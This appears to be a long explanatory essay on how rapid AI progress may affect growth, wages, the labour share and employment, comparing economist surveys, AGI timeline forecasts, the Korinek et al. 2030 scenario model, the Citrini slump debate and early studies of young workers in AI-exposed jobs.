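If AI progresses rapidly, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast. With a labour share of 45% instead of 50%, workers as a group would receive about 13% more and owners about 38% more. This is a mild version of the case in which workers gain although the labour share falls.

The forecasts for household income are harder to reconcile with those for GDP. If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect GDP to more than double between 2025 and 2050, but they expect the median household's income in 2050 to be only 24% above its 2023 level, a rise of 0.8% a year. Population growth and more retired households explain part of the gap. The rest implies either that most of the gains go to households well above the middle, or that economists didn't check their answers against each other.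 Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so perhaps no single economist believes all of them.

Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. They compare labor force participation after rapid progress (55.0%) with participation after slow progress (59.2%), a difference of about 11 million people, and round down. Even their economists' forecast for slow progress is about three percentage points below what the Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, expects for 2050.

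The economists also expect rapid progress to hurt manual workers more than office workers. Skilled trades and industrial jobs would shrink from about 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while office and professional jobs would stay at about 20%. AI experts (the company employees and policy researchers together) expect office and professional jobs to shrink to 18%, and superforecasters expect them to shrink to 16%. The economists' forecasts for particular occupations showed no relationship with a standard measure of exposure to language models.

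### Why the growth forecasts are so low

In their written explanations, the economists most often cite slow adoption and, like Jones, point to how long electricity and computers took. Other reasons they give include trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect ordinary growth in 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had more than 15 years to adopt machines that do most tasks better than people at the same cost. A few remaining human tasks could still hold back growth, as in Jones and Tonetti's work, but 3.5% looks low for this scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions.

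The medians also don't show how uncertain people are. In the rapid-progress scenario, the economists' typical 80% range for 2050 is 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' answers for this scenario and found about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

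The AI experts' median forecast for economic growth in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly was 5.3%, but a quarter of them gave a central estimate of 10% or more. When Karger and colleagues pooled the answers, they capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate. The cap does not affect the medians, but it counts a forecast of 30% as 10%. The pooled results therefore understate both the chance of explosive growth and the disagreement about it.

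### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. The lowest is Acemoglu's, and the highest, 30 percentage points, comes from a model by Epoch AI. Cunningham concluded that the disagreement is mainly about how capable AI will become. Acemoglu based his estimate on the AI of 2023, while Epoch AI assumed that computing power will eventually automate nearly everything.

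Some of these numbers are not personal forecasts. Cunningham quotes the Epoch model's lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a *variance decomposition*, which splits the spread of the forecasts into separate causes. They illustrate it with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Weighting by these chances, A expects growth of 4.4% and B about 2.8%. If B accepted A's 40%, B's forecast would rise to 3.8%, so about two-thirds of the gap between them comes from disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is.

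The economists' real answers for growth in 2030 look very different:

| Cause of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from each economist being very unsure, rather than from disagreement between them. Their different views of AI's economic effects explain about 50 times as much of the disagreement as the different odds they give to rapid progress.

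The method exaggerates that ratio. Participants gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so the calculation has to merge slow and moderate progress. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation treats them as agreeing about AI and counts the difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The economists differed widely on how likely slow progress is, with the middle half giving it a probability of anywhere from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios in 2030 are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so correcting for this would probably reclassify just one or two points of the 16.1% as disagreement about AI, and the conclusion still holds for 2030.

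This conclusion is much less secure for 2050, because the scenarios specify only what AI can do in 2030. Two economists who both assume slow progress until then may still disagree widely about what AI will be able to do in 2045, and the calculation also counts that as a disagreement about economics.

Cunningham and Karger et al. may both be right, since they studied different things. Published models differ widely because their authors make different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. The economists in the survey had to assume the same AI capabilities, but they still disagreed about how quickly firms would use AI and whether new jobs would replace the old ones.

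In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April 2026, Cunningham (2026) writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen and that "things would go bananas" if it did. Other economists may have skipped the same question, which would help to explain the low growth forecasts in the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the New York Times correspondent Ben Casselman, who wrote that economists had often discussed AI with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness".

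### Who answered the survey

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts. Only 147 (3%) finished the survey, and 121 of those, including 69 economists, met the criteria for the final sample. Those invited included Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of them are in the sample. Compared with everyone invited, the economists who took part were younger, less experienced, less cited and more often European.

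Karger and colleagues gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented career stages and regions, which hardly changed the results. But weighting cannot correct for differences they did not measure. Economists willing to spend eight hours forecasting the effects of AI may take the subject more seriously than other economists, or may have more time. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what the profession believes, though it is good evidence of the views of an informed group within it.

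The answers are also getting old. AI agents already finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so for software the "slow" scenario for 2030 comes close to describing late 2026. In a shorter version of the survey, sent to a separate panel in February 2026, the median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. The two groups differ in other ways, so the date may not be the only reason. Although the second panel thought rapid progress was more likely, the two groups' growth forecasts for 2030 if it happens were nearly the same, at 3.0% and 3.3%.

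### What economists want governments to do

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on participation in 2030, according to economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, up to $25,000 a year | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 points |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% | none |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 points |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 point |

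Economists and the public expect similar growth and participation, so their forecasts do not explain why the public is four times as likely to support a job guarantee. Economists also do not simply favor the policy that keeps the most people in work, since the one they like least has the largest expected effect on participation.

Economists favour retraining most, but they think it would raise labour force participation by only one percentage point after rapid AI progress. That is less than half of the difference in participation they expect between slow and rapid progress in 2030.

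The question about support did not mention any scenario, so economists who oppose a basic income in the future they expect might support one if machines took over most work. Some participants wrote that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable. Many economists objected to the 15% sales tax that the proposal included to pay for it.

### How forecasts of AI itself moved in 2026

The separate panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a demanding form of AGI. The AI would have to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

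The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a median date of 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the panel's answers from February, when its experts gave a median probability of 20% to rapid progress by 2030, a scenario that includes capable robots. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. The February question asked which of three descriptions experts would judge to fit best, while the later one required AI to beat people in every office occupation. Questions about what a panel will conclude are also easy to misread, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after an error over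 this kind of framing. A median date for AGI therefore deserves little weight without the definition of AGI behind it.

The panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier, and most experts now compare it to electricity. But they were still too cautious about the near term. When the survey opened in April, the best AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

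The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), its best-known work, describes a scenario in which AI overtakes people at nearly everything within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were later. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026.

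The milestones in their later updates concern AI companies' own work. One is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

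On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

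They moved because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This is important evidence, but it concerns one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The AI 2027 group has also overestimated the pace of progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

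Even if they are right about 2027, the effect on wages would remain uncertain. The rapid scenario, or something beyond it, would have arrived early, and the economists were least certain about that case.

### What company leaders predict

Leaders of AI companies often predict enormous changes, but few of their predictions have both a date and a threshold:

| Who | Prediction | Deadline | What would count as a hit |
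|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | American unemployment of at least 10%, with AI as the main cause |
| Dario Amodei | AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs | About 2030 | Half as many such jobs as in 2025, by a definition fixed in advance |
| Anthropic | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Research of that quality in biology and engineering as well as mathematics |
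| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | AGI within five years | Early 2030 | Depends on each one's definition |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Whole classes of jobs" will disappear while wealth grows | None | Nothing specific |
| Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase | AI "will eliminate jobs" | None | Almost anything |

Karger and colleagues cite the unemployment figure and the remarks by Altman and Dimon, and Tawil cites the claim about entry-level jobs. The AGI predictions come from *AI 2027*. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's official statement of March 2025 and gives reasons for doubting it. Progress since then, especially in mathematics, has made the prediction look less far-fetched, but it covers most disciplines and the deadline is only months away.

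Amodei's unemployment figure is the most useful for this dispute because it clearly conflicts with what economists expect. Their median forecast for 2030 is 5%, or 6% if AI progresses rapidly. But Amodei said only that AI "could" have this effect, so low unemployment in 2030 would not prove him wrong. High unemployment might also come from an ordinary recession. The share of adults with a job would be a better test, because the unemployment rate could stay low while employment collapses if people who lose their jobs give up looking.

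Predictions from outside the industry can be just as imprecise. Tawil cites a report in which Bernie Sanders's office estimated that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The estimate is similar to Rifkin's 1995 figure of 90 million, and neither accounts for how many new jobs would appear.

AI company leaders know about systems they haven't released, but they also have money at stake. Forecasts of powerful AI help them attract investors, staff and customers. It is less clear how this interest affects their forecasts of job losses, because warning of mass unemployment advertises how much work their products can do but also invites taxes and regulation. Their forecasts of what AI will be able to do therefore deserve more weight than their forecasts of unemployment, on which they have no special expertise.

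### What interest rates and share prices can reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their trades might reveal more than a survey. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Firms also want to borrow more if new machines will earn high returns. Both push up long-term interest rates. A standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth in consumption per person

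The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, and θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1% a year and θ is 1. The real rate is then 3% if everyone expects consumption to grow by 2% a year, and 11% if they expect 10%. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, is worth about $41 at a real rate of 3% and $4 at 11%. Anyone who foresaw explosive growth before other investors could make a lot of money by betting against such bonds.

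The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this argument in 2023 to conclude that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. (Halperin also co-wrote the survey.) The method works best for extreme forecasts. Economists expect rapid progress to bring growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5%, which would raise the rate by only about one percentage point in this example. Government borrowing or a change in saving could easily have the same effect.

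High interest rates could reflect either optimism or fear, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone has as little reason to save as someone who expects to get rich. Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down, but the poorer half of households own too little to move the market much. The formula depends on the consumption of people who trade bonds, so it is little help in predicting how the gains will be shared.

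Low rates might also mean that investors have not thought carefully about AI. Even if a few have, they may not be able to correct the price, because betting against 30-year bonds is expensive and a fund's clients may withdraw their money before the bet pays off. Investors with excellent general judgement could still misjudge AI, as the superforecasters have.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. In the simplest model, a share's price is its dividend divided by the return investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. A $5 dividend that grows by 2% a year is worth $100 if investors require 7%. If growth rises to 10% and the required return to 15%, the share is still worth $100.

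A boom in AI stocks may therefore mean that investors expect the whole economy to grow faster, that they expect owners to get a larger share of it, or only that they expect AI companies to take customers from other firms. Workers would gain in some scenarios where growth speeds up and lose in most where owners get a larger share, but stock prices would look much the same.

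## Scenarios to 2030 and what the data show so far

Participants in Karger and colleagues' survey gave separate numbers for growth and employment, which did not have to be consistent with each other. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) links the two in a single model of the United States up to 2030. It describes three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

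The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, which has an interest in how people picture AI's future. Some of the model's inputs come from Anthropic's own data on how people use its chatbot, Claude. On its web page *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic thanks outside economists, including Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo, for their comments, but it did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. The paper lists every assumption, and readers can change the main ones on the web page.

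### How the model works

The model has two groups of workers. Managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers hold "cognitive" jobs, which make up 62% of employment. In the model, AI can do some of the tasks in these jobs but none in other jobs. The split is crude, because nurses count as cognitive workers in the paper even though Anthropic's web page gives nursing as an example of a job that displaced programmers might move into.

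The productivity gain comes from the same kind of calculation that Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel used:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks done with AI × gain per task

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The 0.45 is a logarithm and means that people or machines get 57% more done.) Workers and owners then divide the gain:

0.6 × rise in the wage + 0.4 × rise in the price of capital ≈ TFP gain

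The price of capital here is what a firm pays to use a machine for a year. If that price stayed the same, as Caselli and Manning assume, wages would rise by about 5.5%. But data centres take time to build. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price. In the middle scenario the price rises by 4.6%, so wages rise by only about 1.9%.

Cognitive workers do worse than that average because AI reduces the demand for their work in particular. Their wages adjust slowly, taking a year to close half of the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed. In the meantime, firms lay off the workers they don't want at the going wage. Those workers can look for other kinds of work, but a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. In normal times, an hour spent looking for a job outside one's own group of occupations is only 17% as effective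 as an hour spent looking within it. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8% in the middle scenario and 4% in the extreme one, because they expect many people to be trying to switch at once.

### The three scenarios

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
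| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

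The percentages with a plus or minus sign compare each scenario with an economy that grows by 2% a year without AI.

Total labour income hardly differs between the scenarios. Whether AI adds 1.6% or 32% to GDP, workers as a group end up within 1.5% of what they would have earned anyway, and nearly all the rest goes to the owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, the incomes of the two groups of workers also diverge. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31% lower than without AI, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. The cognitive wage ends up about 6% below its level in mid-2026. (This is the scenario in which, as Tabarrok noted, making up the cognitive workers' loss would take about 9% of GDP.)

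The 34% rise in other wages depends on two conditions that may not last. In the model, robots do not improve quickly, so electricians face no new competition from machines. Cognitive workers also find it very hard to retrain as electricians. In the long run, the model has a single wage for everyone, so electricians would lose much of their advantage.

Unemployment of 11.9% is about twice what the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected after rapid AI progress. Much of it comes from the assumption about how fast wages adjust, since slower adjustment keeps wages higher but leaves more people unemployed. If cognitive wages adjusted at once, they would fall by 42% and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If they adjusted very slowly, 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, while those who kept their jobs would earn 3% more than without AI.

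The most important uncertain number is how quickly investors add capital:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its price | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme | Labour share, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% | 41% |
| 3% (main estimate) | +2.1% | +9.7% | 45% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% | 47% |
| No limit | +5.6% | +30.1% | 49% |

Nobody has measured this number for AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at past rates would provide less than 3%. They chose 3% because companies can borrow worldwide to fund data centres and build them in a year or two. This is fairly accurate for servers, but less so for the power stations that supply them. The average wage gain in the extreme scenario is therefore much less certain than the fall in the labour share, which is large in every row.

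The model can also produce the outcome that pessimists fear most, a so-so technology on a national scale, in which workers lose a lot and the economy gains little. Korinek and colleagues combine the middle scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption to workers and the slowest investment in the table. These assumptions are all within the ranges they consider. GDP rises by 7.2%, but labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP, or about 7% of what workers would have earned. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the economy's gain.

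### What the model leaves out

Some omissions make the scenarios too mild. In the model, a displaced programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas studies of real layoffs show that people who find new work typically lose 10–20% of their pay. AI speeds up the model's research only by increasing the research budget, so even the extreme scenario raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6% by 2030, which several reviewers thought too low. The model also leaves out robots that take over physical work, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

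Other omissions could make the model too pessimistic. It includes no government response, and some reviewers doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all. For example, cheaper legal advice might bring in so many new clients that law firms hire more staff. The model allows for some extra demand, but σ is 0.5, so each task that AI helps people do faster still needs fewer of them.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect AI to do, and ran the answers of the 3,259 who replied to every question through the model. The typical result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%, though this does not make that scenario more likely. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by half or more.

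The most disputed omission is consumer spending. In the model, firms can always sell what they produce, so layoffs never lead to further layoffs by leaving people with less to spend.

### Whether lost wages could cause a slump

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published in February 2026, is an imaginary memo to investors from June 2028 that describes such a chain of layoffs. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, and the workers spend less. Companies that sell to them lose revenue, so they cut costs by buying more AI and laying off more people. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and American shares have fallen by 38%. Citrini calls this a spiral with "no natural brake", because companies keep buying AI to save money even as their sales fall. In its example, a firm that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million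 and $20 million.

Citrini labelled the piece a scenario rather than a prediction, but it gripped Wall Street for a week, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). Economists were mostly scornful. Albrecht's reply in Economic Forces, *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), starts from the accounting rule that every dollar of output is a dollar of income for somebody. By that rule, Citrini's "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the economy, cannot exist. If workers receive less, owners receive more, and they will spend or invest it. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) makes the same point and treats people who don't move to the regions that AI enriches as the greater concern.

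The accounting rule is correct, but it doesn't rule out a slump. Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers receive 60 and spend all of it, while owners receive 40, spend half and save the rest. Firms invest the 20 that owners save. Then automation cuts the labour share to 50%:

| | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Labour share 50%, investment still 20 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
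| Labour share 50%, investment rises to 25 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

In the second row, owners try to save more than firms want to invest. Goods go unsold, firms cut production, and output falls until saving is back to 20. The remaining 80 of output is still all somebody's income. In the third row, investment absorbs the extra saving and there is no slump, but workers are still worse off because automation has not raised output in this example. Whether there is a slump depends on whether owners' extra income is spent, either on consumption or on investment.

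Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, build this mechanism into a full model. In their model, if the central bank does nothing, output falls even though automation makes workers more productive. If it cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, firms invest more and the same technology causes a boom. Fornaro and Wolf do not claim that a slump is the likely outcome.

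Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles for the central bank. Early on, automation reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall to keep everyone in work. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so the bank has to accept some inflation to bring real wages down. Later, once the investment boom fades, weak spending by workers may require an interest rate below zero, which a central bank can hardly set. They therefore suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which makes workers cheaper to hire and gives them more to spend.

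American interest rates were high enough in September 2026 to hold back the housing market, so the Federal Reserve still had room for large cuts that could slow a downturn, which Citrini's scenario leaves out. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, also thinks AI probably won't crash the economy and that governments would know what to do if it did. In the newsletter Very Serious, the economist Brad DeLong calls Citrini's argument "a conjuring trick", because productivity gains that raise most people's real incomes would not make them spend less. His objection assumes that AI will raise most people's incomes, which is disputed.

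Investment in AI is enormous, which supports Albrecht's reply. But it adds less to American incomes than its size suggests, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that net imports of the large computers used for AI reached a rate of $450 billion a year in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server adds nothing to GDP, because its price is added as investment and subtracted as an import.

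*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that extra spending by owners and by workers who benefit from AI offsets about 86% of the spending lost by exposed workers. That leaves a small shortfall of about a third of a cent for every dollar of income from AI, though within the range of uncertainty the net effect on spending could be positive.

#### Whether firms would see it coming

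*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competition leads companies to lay off workers even if layoffs hurt sales. In its model, each firm gets the whole saving from replacing a worker but bears only its own share of the lost sales.

With their illustrative numbers, a worker costs $100 and the AI that replaces them costs $30, so the firm saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay elsewhere, which leaves them with $70 less income. They would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 in sales. It gains $66.50, while the industry as a whole gains $35. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them together.

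Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task would correct this. In this example the tax would be $31.50, the part of the lost sales that falls on the other nine firms. They find that a basic income or a tax on profits would not correct it, because neither changes what a firm gains from replacing one more worker.

This explains well why foresight alone would not stop a spiral, but it is weak evidence that one would happen. In the basic model, firms always produce the same amount, so lost spending only lowers prices. Buyers gain what sellers lose from the lower prices, but the calculation leaves out that gain. It therefore shows that firms can compete away their own profits, but not that the economy would produce less.

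### Studies of workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI already affects employment comes from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use ADP's monthly records to compare workers of the same age in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. In the first version, from August 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed jobs. The estimate rose to 16% in the November 2025 version and to 19% in the latest revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which extends the data to June 2026.

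The 19% figure means that employment in exposed jobs is that far below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs for the same age group, not that 19% of those jobs were lost. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

Several details point to AI. The 2025 version compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for one company would not explain the result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Leaving out technology firms, or jobs that people can do from home, did not change the pattern. The gap has also widened for a year as AI has improved, which makes it harder to dismiss as a one-off correction after the pandemic hiring boom.

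The strongest reason for doubt is a 2025 Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Karger and colleagues describe. It found a similar decline among young workers but no link between the decline and whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, firms that use it should have cut back more than firms that don't, so something else may be reducing demand for young people in these jobs. But AI could also affect firms that don't use it. They might stop hiring because they expect to need fewer people later, or because they lose customers to firms that use AI.

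Other studies look at larger groups and find smaller effects. A 2025 study by Gimbel and others tracked the shares of American workers in occupations with different exposure to AI and found them broadly stable. This is compatible with the payroll study, because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

Davis (2026), also summarised by Karger and colleagues, compared whole sectors and found that employment in those most exposed to AI has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. AI could still be a cause of the lag. In Korinek and colleagues' model, wages adjust slowly, so employers respond to weaker demand partly by employing fewer people. The payroll data show the same pattern of falling employment with little change in pay. Average pay can also rise when a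 firm stops hiring juniors, because the remaining staff are more senior.

In the newest study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to examine the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting those who want a job but have stopped looking adds nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

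Both results can be true. Fairlie and Wu count all recent graduates, whatever job they take, so a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager counts as employed. The same person would be missing from an exposed occupation in the payroll data. Unemployment rates cannot show whether young people are settling for worse jobs. A household survey also covers relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a small increase.

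Slower hiring would also explain why experienced workers seem unaffected. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. Given the evidence as a whole, AI is probably having a real but narrow effect on young workers, though the Danish result leaves its size uncertain.

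Companies' own announcements are less useful. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. But Oxford Economics said in a report described by Fortune (2026) that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak sales or overhiring.

### The national figures

| United States | Latest figure | Period |
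|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.2% | September 2026 |
| Jobs added in the month | 29,000 | September 2026 |
| Growth in output per hour | about 1.4% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Labour share | 52.8%, the lowest since 1947 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Corporate profit margins, as a share of GDP | 14.9%, a record | Second quarter of 2026 |

The first two figures come from EconoTimes and the rest from Roytburg. The figure for output per hour follows from the other two changes: output grew 1.7% while hours worked grew 0.3%.

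The 52.8% covers only businesses, not government, so it is a different measure from the 60% in Korinek and colleagues' model, which is a conventional figure for the United States. Only changes in the same measure are comparable, and setting the 52.8% beside the scenarios could wrongly suggest that the country is already halfway to the extreme one.

The labour share began falling well before AI. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it fell by nine percentage points between 2000 and 2023. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the latest record came from a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring and capital spending. Korinek and colleagues' starting estimate, that AI was doing about 1.4% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, supports him. Even if AI did all of those tasks alone and created no new work, shifting the pay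 for them to capital would lower the labour share by less than one percentage point.

AI could still be adding to the decline in ways this estimate leaves out, for example through the large profits of a few technology companies. Daco thinks AI has so far mainly increased the concentration of profits. He also estimates that workers' pay after inflation was flat or slightly down in the second quarter, whereas Autor and Kausik's argument would predict rising wages alongside the falling share. But a single quarter with high oil prices is a poor test of a long-run theory.

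According to an analyst quoted by Roytburg, economic growth has been modest despite booming investment, partly because of imported servers. Even if building data centres did raise growth, that would not show that the substantial scenario had arrived, because growth in that scenario comes from AI doing people's work. Building data centres would raise spending even if nobody found a use for them.

### Readings that would separate the scenarios

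All three scenarios begin from the same point in mid-2026, and Korinek and colleagues find that they hardly diverge before 2028. Their formulas for how AI spreads give these shares of the economy's tasks:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

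By the start of 2029, AI's share of tasks would be more than twice as large in the substantial scenario as in the modest one, and more than five times as large in the extreme one. This makes it the best early indicator, but it is hard to measure. The estimate for 2026 combines Claude's usage data with a government survey of firms, and much of the data dates from late 2025, before the latest AI agents. Surveying firms only on whether they use AI would not be enough, because many of the 18% that did in late 2025 used it for only a few tasks.

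Employment among experienced office workers would be a better indication of which scenario is unfolding than employment among beginners. Cognitive employment falls by 0.5% between mid-2026 and 2030 in the modest scenario, 3.9% in the substantial one and 21.5% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario would require large job losses among people over 25, and the data show none so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the payroll data by age and exposure to AI, so any spread of losses to older workers should appear there fairly soon.

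Comparing pay in cognitive jobs with pay in other jobs is another good test, because a recession or a rise in oil prices affects both groups. By 2030, other workers' wages rise relative to cognitive wages by less than 1% in the modest scenario, about 6% in the substantial one and about 50% in the extreme one. But if wages adjust more slowly than the model assumes, the change would appear in employment first.

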